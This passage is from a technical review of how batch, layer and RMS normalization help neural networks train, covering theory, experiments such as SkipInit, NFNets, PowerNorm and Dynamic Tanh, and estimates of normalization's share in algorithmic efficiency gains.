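Suppose $w = (3, 4)$, with squared length 25, and the gradient is $(0.8, -0.6)$, with length 1. A learning rate of 1 moves the weights to $(2.2, 4.6)$. Their squared length is now 26, and the effective rate has barely changed, from 0.040 to 0.038. A learning rate of 10 moves them to $(-5, 10)$, with squared length 125, and the effective rate falls from 0.4 to 0.08. A rate that is much too high corrects itself within a few steps, while a moderate one stays almost as it was. (Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, works in the other direction by shortening them.)

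Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, turned this into a convergence theorem. If the learning rate is too high, the weights grow until the effective rate falls below a threshold. From then on, every step lowers the loss, and because the loss has a minimum, the weights can't grow forever. With full-batch gradient descent, the smallest gradient found in $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, whatever fixed learning rate the scale-invariant weights use, which matches the best guarantee for a carefully tuned rate. With minibatch training, the smallest gradient shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

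The theorem requires a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU, and a well-chosen learning rate for the scale and shift parameters. Its constants can grow exponentially with depth. It guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen at a poor solution.

Arora and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive about what happens in practice. They trained a normalized VGG-style network with ReLU using both ordinary minibatch training and a version that rescaled each scale-invariant weight vector to its previous length after every step. The rescaling kept normalization but switched off the automatic adjustment. Ordinary training brought the training loss to zero at every learning rate they tried for these weights, from 0.01 to 100, whereas the rescaled version got stuck at a high loss when the rate was large. Since both versions normalized their activations, controlling the activations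 can't be the whole reason that normalized networks tolerate very high rates. At modest rates such as 0.1, however, the two versions trained almost identically, so automatic adjustment seems to protect against bad settings more than it speeds up training at good ones.

Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, drew a different benefit from the same property. For inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix $S$, batch normalization replaces the weights by

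$$\tilde{w} = g\,\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^\top S w}}$$

so that $w$ sets only the direction and the learned scale $g$ sets the length. They studied a single unit that separates two classes, with normally distributed data. In that case, every point where the gradient vanishes lies on one line through the origin, whatever the loss function. A method that searches for the direction and the length separately can exploit this, and Kohler and colleagues proved that its error shrinks by a constant factor per step, much faster than the known guarantees for ordinary gradient descent.

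Their method is not quite batch normalization, though. It adapts the step size for the direction and searches separately for the best length. When they tested normalization with ordinary fixed steps, it performed about as well as gradient descent without normalization. They concluded that separating length from direction does not by itself capture the full potential of these methods, which makes it a weak candidate for the main explanation.

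### Quieter residual branches

In a residual network, each block outputs $x + f(x)$, where $x$ arrives by the skip connection and $f(x)$ comes from the block's own layers, called the residual branch. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, tracked the variance of the activations through such a network before training. With standard initialization and without batch normalization, the branch's output has the same variance as its input and is uncorrelated with it. The variance therefore doubles at every block, growing by a factor of about $10^{15}$ over 50 blocks.

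With batch normalization at the start of the branch, the branch's output has a variance of about 1 however large its input is. The total variance grows by only 1 per block and reaches about $\ell$ at block $\ell$. The branch contributes $1/(\ell + 1)$ of the variance of the block's output, or about 1% at block 99. Most blocks in a deep network therefore initially pass on their input almost unchanged, and gradients travel back through the skip connections just as easily.

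If this is why deep residual networks can train, shrinking the branches' outputs by other means should work too. De and Smith removed batch normalization and multiplied each branch's output by a single learned number $\alpha$, a method they called SkipInit. They trained Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 64, using the best learning rate for each case. In the table, $d$ is the number of residual blocks.

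| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| SkipInit, $\alpha$ starting at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| SkipInit, $\alpha$ starting at $1/\sqrt{d}$ | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| SkipInit, $\alpha$ starting at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| No normalization, each block's output divided by $\sqrt{2}$ | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |

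In the last row, dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ stops the variance from doubling, so the activations no longer explode, but the branch still contributes as much as the skip connection. The 1,000-layer network still failed. Preventing the explosion that Bjorck and colleagues observed is therefore not enough at great depth. The branches also have to contribute little compared with the skip connection at the start of training.

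This explains why batch normalization and residual connections work so well together, but not the original success of batch normalization, because the 2015 Inception network had no residual connections.

### Noise from the minibatch

The noise that each minibatch adds to the activations may discourage the network from relying on details of particular training images. Ioffe and Szegedy's 1% gain in accuracy from better shuffling fits this explanation, although Inception without batch normalization might have gained from it too.

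De and Smith tested the idea more directly by varying the number of images that share a mean and variance, since larger groups give less noisy estimates. From two images upward, the training loss fell steadily as the group grew, but test accuracy peaked at about 64 images and then declined. Beyond that size, the network fit its training data better but did worse on new data, so the noise seems to help by regularizing the network.

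Bjorck and colleagues proposed a different source of helpful noise, the error from estimating the full gradient on a minibatch. The variance of this error in each step is at most $\eta^2 C/m$ for learning rate $\eta$ and $m$ images, where $C$ measures how much the gradients of individual images vary. Raising the learning rate increases the noise, much as shrinking the minibatch does, and they argued that the noise leads training to solutions that work better on new images. In their account, normalization improves accuracy indirectly, by permitting a higher learning rate.

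Neither kind of noise explains faster training, since normalization also helped Santurkar and colleagues' deep linear network, which had no minibatch noise.

### Where the explanations conflict

The explanation based on noise in the statistics is compatible with all the others, because it concerns accuracy on new images, while they mostly concern how fast or how deep a network can train. Smoothness and scale invariance are also compatible with each other, because both offer reasons why large steps are safe. The sharpest conflict is over whether large steps are the main benefit, as Bjorck and colleagues argued, or a secondary one, as De and Smith concluded for residual networks. The answer depends on how networks with and without normalization compare at equal learning rates. Two other disputed points are whether the benefits require minibatch statistics and whether normalization keeps gradients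 under control in every deep network.

### Comparisons at equal learning rates

De and Smith trained a 16-layer Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 over a wide range of batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately with and without normalization. With small batches, the best learning rates were similar for both networks and far below the highest rates at which either could train, yet the normalized network still reached higher test accuracy and lower training loss. Its tolerance for higher learning rates helped only with large batches, which are useful for splitting training across many processors.

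On ImageNet, the 2.3-fold saving in training steps from normalization alone also came at an unchanged learning rate.

Bjorck and colleagues found no benefit from batch normalization at a learning rate of 0.0001, but the normalized network's steps may have been too small at that rate. In the middle layer they measured, the plain network's initial gradients were almost a hundred times larger, so the same rate initially moved its weights almost a hundred times as far. Raising the normalized network's rate a thousandfold, to 0.1, therefore made its initial steps in that layer only about ten times as long as the plain network's at 0.0001.

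The SkipInit results suggest a way to reconcile the two findings. With SkipInit, De and Smith's 1,000-layer network without normalization trained best at a learning rate of 0.25, the same as its normalized counterpart and 2,500 times the rate that Bjorck and colleagues' plain network needed. The architectures differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But it implies that very deep residual networks can use high learning rates largely because the output of their residual branches is small at initialization. Bjorck and colleagues were probably right that their plain network suffered from its low learning rate, and De and Smith's account explains why the rate had to be so low.

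### Reproducing the benefit without minibatch statistics

De and Smith compared batch normalization with SkipInit in a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, using one run at each learning rate. With minibatches of 256, accuracy was 75.0% with normalization and 74.9% with SkipInit. Adding dropout raised SkipInit's accuracy to 75.6%, which suggests that another regularizer can replace the noise from batch normalization. With minibatches of 4,096, accuracy was still 74.9% with normalization but fell to 70.8% with SkipInit, or 72.7% with SkipInit and dropout. SkipInit shrinks the output of the residual branches but does not make the weights scale-invariant, and networks need the highest learning rates when minibatches are large.

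Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, closed that gap. They listed four benefits of batch normalization and replaced each one separately:

- **Quiet branches.** They multiplied each branch's output by a small constant, typically 0.2, and also by a learned number that starts at zero.
- **Centered activations.** ReLU's outputs are never negative, so activations for different images become more and more alike with depth. Brock and colleagues prevented this by subtracting the mean from each unit's incoming weights and dividing by their standard deviation.
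- **Regularization.** They used dropout and strong data augmentation.
- **Large minibatches.** They limited each unit's gradient to a small fraction of the length of its weights, typically 1% ("adaptive gradient clipping").

Brock and colleagues' NFNet-F1 matched the 84.7% ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading normalized network, and trained 8.7 times faster per step. Most of that speedup comes from a different architecture, so it is fairer to compare the same designs with and without batch normalization. The normalized versions were slightly less accurate and 20% to 40% slower to train, and the two largest became unstable, which Brock and colleagues attributed to low-precision arithmetic.

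The advantage was clearer after pre-training on 300 million labeled images. When Brock and colleagues then fine-tuned ordinary ResNets on ImageNet, the versions without normalization did better at every depth and image size, typically by about one percentage point. They suspected that the regularizing effect of batch normalization hurts performance when there is so much data.

The networks built by Brock and colleagues show that image classifiers can do without minibatch statistics, and the dependence between images that they create, but not that classifiers can do without scale invariance. Subtracting the mean of a unit's weights and dividing by their standard deviation gives the same result if all the weights double, so the convolutional layers are still scale-invariant, as they are with batch normalization. The size of a step relative to the weights therefore still adjusts automatically,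 and gradient clipping adds a second control over it.

### Exploding gradients in deep normalized networks

Ioffe and Szegedy had conjectured that batch normalization might make each layer pass small signals back with little stretching or shrinking. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, proved the opposite for very wide, fully connected networks with random initial weights and no residual connections. With ReLU and large minibatches, the squared length of the gradient grows at each layer, going back from the output, by a factor of

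$$\frac{\pi}{\pi - 1} \approx 1.467$$

Over 50 layers with batch normalization, the gradient grows about 14,000-fold. Suitable initial weights can prevent such growth in a network without normalization, but changing their variance has no effect here because batch normalization cancels the scale of the weights. The activations stay well behaved in the forward pass, but two almost identical minibatches become less alike with each layer. The gradient must therefore be large, since a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output.

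Yang and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks of different depths on MNIST. Beyond about 50 layers, training failed at every batch size, and they found nearly the same limit on CIFAR-10 and with a different optimizer. Deeper networks could train when the activation functions behaved more linearly or when the normalization formula used a much larger $\epsilon$. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits: Batch Normalization Without Gradient Explosion* (2023) addresses the same problem.

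Scale invariance explains how networks of 10 to 50 layers trained despite their exploding gradients. In the first step, enormous gradients made the early layers' weights much larger. Because larger weights receive smaller gradients, the gradients were then of similar size across many layers. In deeper networks, the early layers' weights grew so large in that step that they hardly changed afterward.

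The theorem doesn't contradict Bjorck and colleagues' finding that normalization made gradients smaller, because their network had residual connections. When the residual branches contribute little at initialization, most of the gradient bypasses the layers that would enlarge it. Without residual connections, batch normalization can make a 100-layer network untrainable, even though it made 1,000-layer residual networks trainable.

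## Layer normalization in transformers and the credit for efficiency gains

Current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a list of numbers called features, and passes these lists through a stack of residual blocks. The normalization layers in these blocks use layer normalization or a simplified version of it, and almost never use minibatch statistics.

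### Normalizing across features

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, kept the arithmetic of batch normalization but averaged over the features of one example instead of over the examples in a minibatch. For an example with features $a_1, \ldots, a_H$, it computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}(a_i - \mu)^2, \qquad y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{a_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_i$$

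Each feature still has its own learned scale and shift. In a transformer, every token counts as a separate example.

Take a minibatch of two examples, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9), and leave out the learned scale and shift.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Example B | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| A after batch normalization | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B after batch normalization | +1 | +1 | +1 |
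| A after layer normalization | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| B after layer normalization | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |

Suppose a batch contains two examples, A and B, and each feature value in B is three times the corresponding value in A. Batch normalization normalizes each feature across the batch, which removes the differences between features but preserves the difference between A and B. Layer normalization instead normalizes each example across its own features, so it preserves the differences between features and gives A and B identical outputs. A's output never depends on B under layer normalization, because it is computed only from A's features.

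The two methods also differ in their scale invariance. With batch normalization, each unit's weights can be rescaled separately without changing the output. Ba and colleagues showed that layer normalization preserves the output only when the whole weight matrix is multiplied by one constant, because all the units share one mean and one variance. Even this weaker property disappears if normalization comes before the weights, as it usually does in current transformers. The automatic adjustment of step sizes that Arora and colleagues analyzed therefore doesn't carry over directly to those weights.

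Ba and colleagues justified their method with the 2015 explanation, that it would reduce "covariate shift". *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) still gave internal covariate shift as the reason for layer normalization a year after Santurkar and colleagues' experiments.

### Why minibatch statistics suit text poorly

Ba and colleagues designed layer normalization for recurrent networks, the standard networks for text at the time. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and applies the same weights at every step. The obvious way to add batch normalization is to store a separate mean and variance for each step, but then a sentence longer than any in the training data has steps with no stored statistics. Layer normalization avoids this problem because it computes the mean and variance from the current step alone.

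Large models add a second difficulty for batch normalization, because engineers often have to split them across many machines, with too few examples on each for steady statistics. On handwritten digits, Ba and colleagues found that layer normalization worked well with minibatches of both 128 and 4 examples.

A language model generates text one token at a time, so batch normalization has to rely on its stored statistics, whereas layer normalization performs the same calculation in training and in use. Batch normalization can also leak information in training. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, but a mean over the whole minibatch includes the later tokens.

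Ba and colleagues found that with layer normalization, a recurrent model that matched captions to images reached its best validation result in 60% of the time it took without it. On a question-answering task, layer normalization also trained faster than a version of batch normalization adapted to recurrent networks. But batch normalization did better in their preliminary tests on convolutional networks. They suggested this was because units near the edge of an image are rarely active, so their statistics differ too much from those of other units in the same layer.

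### The PowerNorm comparison

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *PowerNorm*, measured how unstable minibatch statistics are in text. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs and a transformer on German-to-English translation, both with batch normalization. At the first normalization layer, they tracked how far each minibatch's mean and variance were from the running averages used at inference. The distance stayed close to zero in the ResNet but was orders of magnitude larger in the transformer, with extreme outliers, and the transformer's gap in the variance grew during training. The parts of the gradient that pass through the mean and variance also had large outliers, which died out during training in the ResNet but persisted in the transformer.

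They then compared normalization methods on two translation tasks and two language-modeling tasks. The translation tasks were scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with human translations; higher is better. The language-modeling tasks were scored with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that a model's predictions leave open; lower is better.

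| Task | Layer norm | Batch norm | Batch norm variant without centering | PowerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT14 translation (BLEU) | 35.5 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 35.9 |
| WMT14 translation (BLEU) | 29.5 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 53.2 | 60.7 | 55.3 | 47.6 |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 20.9 | 27.2 | 21.3 | 17.9 |

The variant in the fourth column divides by the square root of the average squared activation, without subtracting the minibatch mean. The average squared activation fluctuated far less than the variance. This change alone closed most of the gap to layer normalization on three of the four tasks, which is good evidence that unstable statistics were a large part of the problem. PowerNorm goes further and divides by a running average over past minibatches. It beat layer normalization on all four tasks, so statistics taken across examples can work for text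 if they are steady enough.

The size of the gap between batch and layer normalization is less certain. Shen and colleagues kept the training settings that earlier work had chosen for layer normalization, and batch normalization might have done better with settings chosen for it. In the translation models, they replaced layer normalization only in the encoder, which reads the source sentence. The decoder, which writes the translation, kept layer normalization, so replacing it there too might have widened the gap.

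### RMSNorm and transformers without normalization

Language models have since dropped the centering step from layer normalization as well. RMSNorm, the method that Zhang and Sennrich proposed, divides each token's features by their root mean square:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j} a_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square, turns both (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9) into about (0.46, 0.93, 1.39). *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists T5, LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen, InternLM and DeepSeek among the language models that use it.

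Zhu and colleagues also asked whether transformers need normalization at all. They plotted the outputs of trained layer normalization layers against their inputs. For any one token, the plot is a straight line, because the layer subtracts one number and divides by another. The layer divides tokens with widely spread features by a larger number, so their lines are flatter. In the deeper layers, the lines together form an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values lie on its nearly straight middle part, and the curve compresses the few extreme ones.

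The function tanh has the same shape, so Zhu and colleagues replaced every normalization layer with what they called Dynamic Tanh:

$$y_i = \gamma_i \tanh(\alpha a_i) + \beta_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single learned number for the whole layer. The function treats each activation separately and computes no mean or variance. LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were trained on 200 billion tokens, once with RMSNorm and once with Dynamic Tanh. At every size, the two versions had identical average scores on 15 tasks, and their training losses differed by at most 0.01. The language models needed some adjustment, including a careful choice of $\alpha$'s starting value, which had to be smaller in wider networks.

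Two of their other experiments bear on why normalization helps. When they removed the tanh and kept only the learned scale, a vision transformer (which treats patches of an image as tokens) reached 61.0% accuracy on ImageNet and then diverged, so limiting extreme activations seems essential. They also tried SkipInit, which De and Smith had used to train residual image networks without normalization. After a search for the best learning rate, the same transformer reached only 74.1%, compared with 82.3% with layer normalization. SkipInit makes residual branches contribute little at the start of training, which was nearly enough to replace normalization in De and Smith's convolutional networks but not in this transformer.

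Dynamic Tanh still reproduces some of normalization's effects. During training, its learned scale $\alpha$ closely followed one over the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, which is the rescaling normalization would have computed. But $\alpha$ is a single number per layer, so it can't adapt to each token, and the tanh has to limit extreme values.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better function and chose the error function, another S-shaped curve, with a learned shift added to its input. It raised the vision transformer's accuracy to 82.8% and also beat layer normalization on image generation, speech and DNA sequences. On the language model GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, it only matched layer normalization's validation loss of 2.94, while Dynamic Tanh was slightly worse at 2.97. In every model they tested, the normalized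 version fit its training data best. They concluded that their function helps on new data because it adapts less closely to the training data.

Batch normalization remains standard in convolutional networks, and Dynamic Tanh was a poor replacement for it in ResNets in preliminary tests by Zhu and colleagues. But convolutional networks don't require it. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, uses layer normalization and reached 83.7% accuracy on ImageNet in the same group's tests.

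### Dividing up a 44-fold gain in image classification

Because normalization speeds up training, estimates of AI progress often give it a share of the credit. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs $C_{\text{old}}$ arithmetic operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs $C_{\text{new}}$, the gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

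Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this idea to ImageNet. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 79.1% of images. By 2019, EfficientNet could match that accuracy with 44 times less computation, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

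Hernandez and Brown credited batch normalization with "some meaningful portion" of this gain, on three grounds. The first was the 14-fold speedup from 2015. The second was that ShuffleNet, an efficient network from 2017, failed to learn when they tried to train it without batch normalization. The third was a rough calculation based on a later version of ShuffleNet, which was 25 times as efficient as AlexNet. They assumed that its sparser connections accounted for a factor of 4.3, the gain that GoogLeNet had achieved in 2014 with a design inspired by sparsity. Dividing 25 by 4.3 leaves a factor of 5.8 for batch normalization and residual connections together.

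The figures of 14 and 5.8 are hard to reconcile. If batch normalization had contributed its full 14-fold gain to ShuffleNet, residual connections would have had to make training about 2.4 times less efficient. The 14-fold figure is a poor estimate of batch normalization's share of the gain, partly because it includes seven other changes to the training recipe. It also measures a reduction in training steps, although Hernandez and Brown describe it as a saving in arithmetic operations.

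The accuracy targets also differ. Ioffe and Szegedy measured the time to reach Inception's peak accuracy, near the end of its training. AlexNet's accuracy is a much easier target, and GoogLeNet reached it in one-eleventh as many passes through the data as AlexNet needed. A technique may save much more computation late in training than early on, or the reverse.

The efficiency gain can't be calculated from the failed ShuffleNet run either, because the network never reached the target and there is no measurement of the compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown suspected that careful initialization would have fixed the problem, and the normalizer-free networks of 2021 make that plausible. The run shows that ShuffleNet's standard recipe depended on batch normalization, but not how efficient a recipe designed without it could have been.

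Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that properly attributing the gains would require removing each feature from successful models in turn, and that gains may combine unpredictably. Their measurements were also sensitive to training settings. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. They started most networks at a learning rate of 0.1 but those from before batch normalization at 0.01, so the learning rate could explain part of any difference between the two groups. The total gain also depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. Stopping after 62 passes through the data instead of 90 would have lowered AlexNet's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but it would have reduced the total gain from 44-fold to 30-fold.

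*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) examined how much such estimates depend on the chosen target. It estimated that the computation needed to reach 60% accuracy on the first guess halved every 7.7 months, while the computation needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months, more than ten times as fast. Older networks may need enormous amounts of computation to reach a high target, if they can reach it at all, so a high target makes newer methods look far better. These figures concern the pace of progress and don't imply that the 44-fold total is wrong by a factor of ten. But the choice of target also matters in the 2015 experiment. BN-x30 reached 74.8% accuracy and plain Inception never did, so no finite gain could be calculated for that target.

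### Gains measured in language models

Language models offer more direct tests, though of different techniques. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute-equivalent gain from layer normalization at 1.67. That number describes one recurrent network from 2016, because it comes from Ba and colleagues' caption-matching experiment, in which the network with layer normalization converged in 60% of the baseline's time (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67).

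Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments on small versions of GPT-2. They trained a baseline for 50,000 steps, then counted how many steps the same model needed to reach the baseline's final loss with a given technique added. Layer normalization gave a gain of 1.84 in a model with about 50 million parameters and 1.42 in one with about 110 million. They classify it as a technique that helps at every scale, but the gain was smaller in the larger model, and two sizes are too few to show how much it would help a large model.

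Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested normalization in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured the computation each version needed to reach the same loss, trying several learning rates for each. Moving RMSNorm from after each block's layers to before them reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.87. Replacing layer normalization with RMSNorm, with both placed before the layers, reduced it by a factor of 1.09. These figures don't measure the gain from normalization itself, because every version tested was normalized.

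Gundlach and colleagues also tested whether such gains multiply. They built a "retro" transformer that undid four improvements at once: the two changes to normalization (counted as one improvement), a newer activation function, a newer way of encoding word order, and a newer learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the total would be 3.55, but the measured total was 1.33, less than the 1.87 they had measured for the position of RMSNorm alone. When they included the switch from LSTMs, an older recurrent design, to transformers, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. They suggest that removing one part from a modern design does extra damage because the remaining parts were chosen to work with it.

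The size of the shortfall depends on how the combined gain is measured. Curves fitted across many model sizes give 1.33, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. In Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model, three techniques together gave a gain of 3.48, compared with 3.65 from multiplying their separate gains. Combined gains are therefore sometimes close to the product of the separate gains, but this can't be assumed without testing the combination.

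Gundlach and colleagues' wider aim was to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their latest revision accounts for a factor of about 3,360, down from 6,930 in the abstract they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Most of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and training data. All the other changes, including those to normalization, together account for a factor of about 2.6. Even the retro transformer has layer normalization, so this smaller factor excludes whatever layer normalization contributed to making transformers trainable, which counts as part of the switch to transformers.

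None of these numbers measures batch normalization. Layer normalization averages over different values, adds no noise from other examples, and gives the weights a weaker form of scale invariance. The gain also depends on the network. Transformers performed worse when Shen and colleagues replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, while Ba and colleagues found that batch normalization worked better in convolutional networks. The unnormalized baselines also differ, since GPT-2 still has residual connections and the Inception network of 2015 had none.
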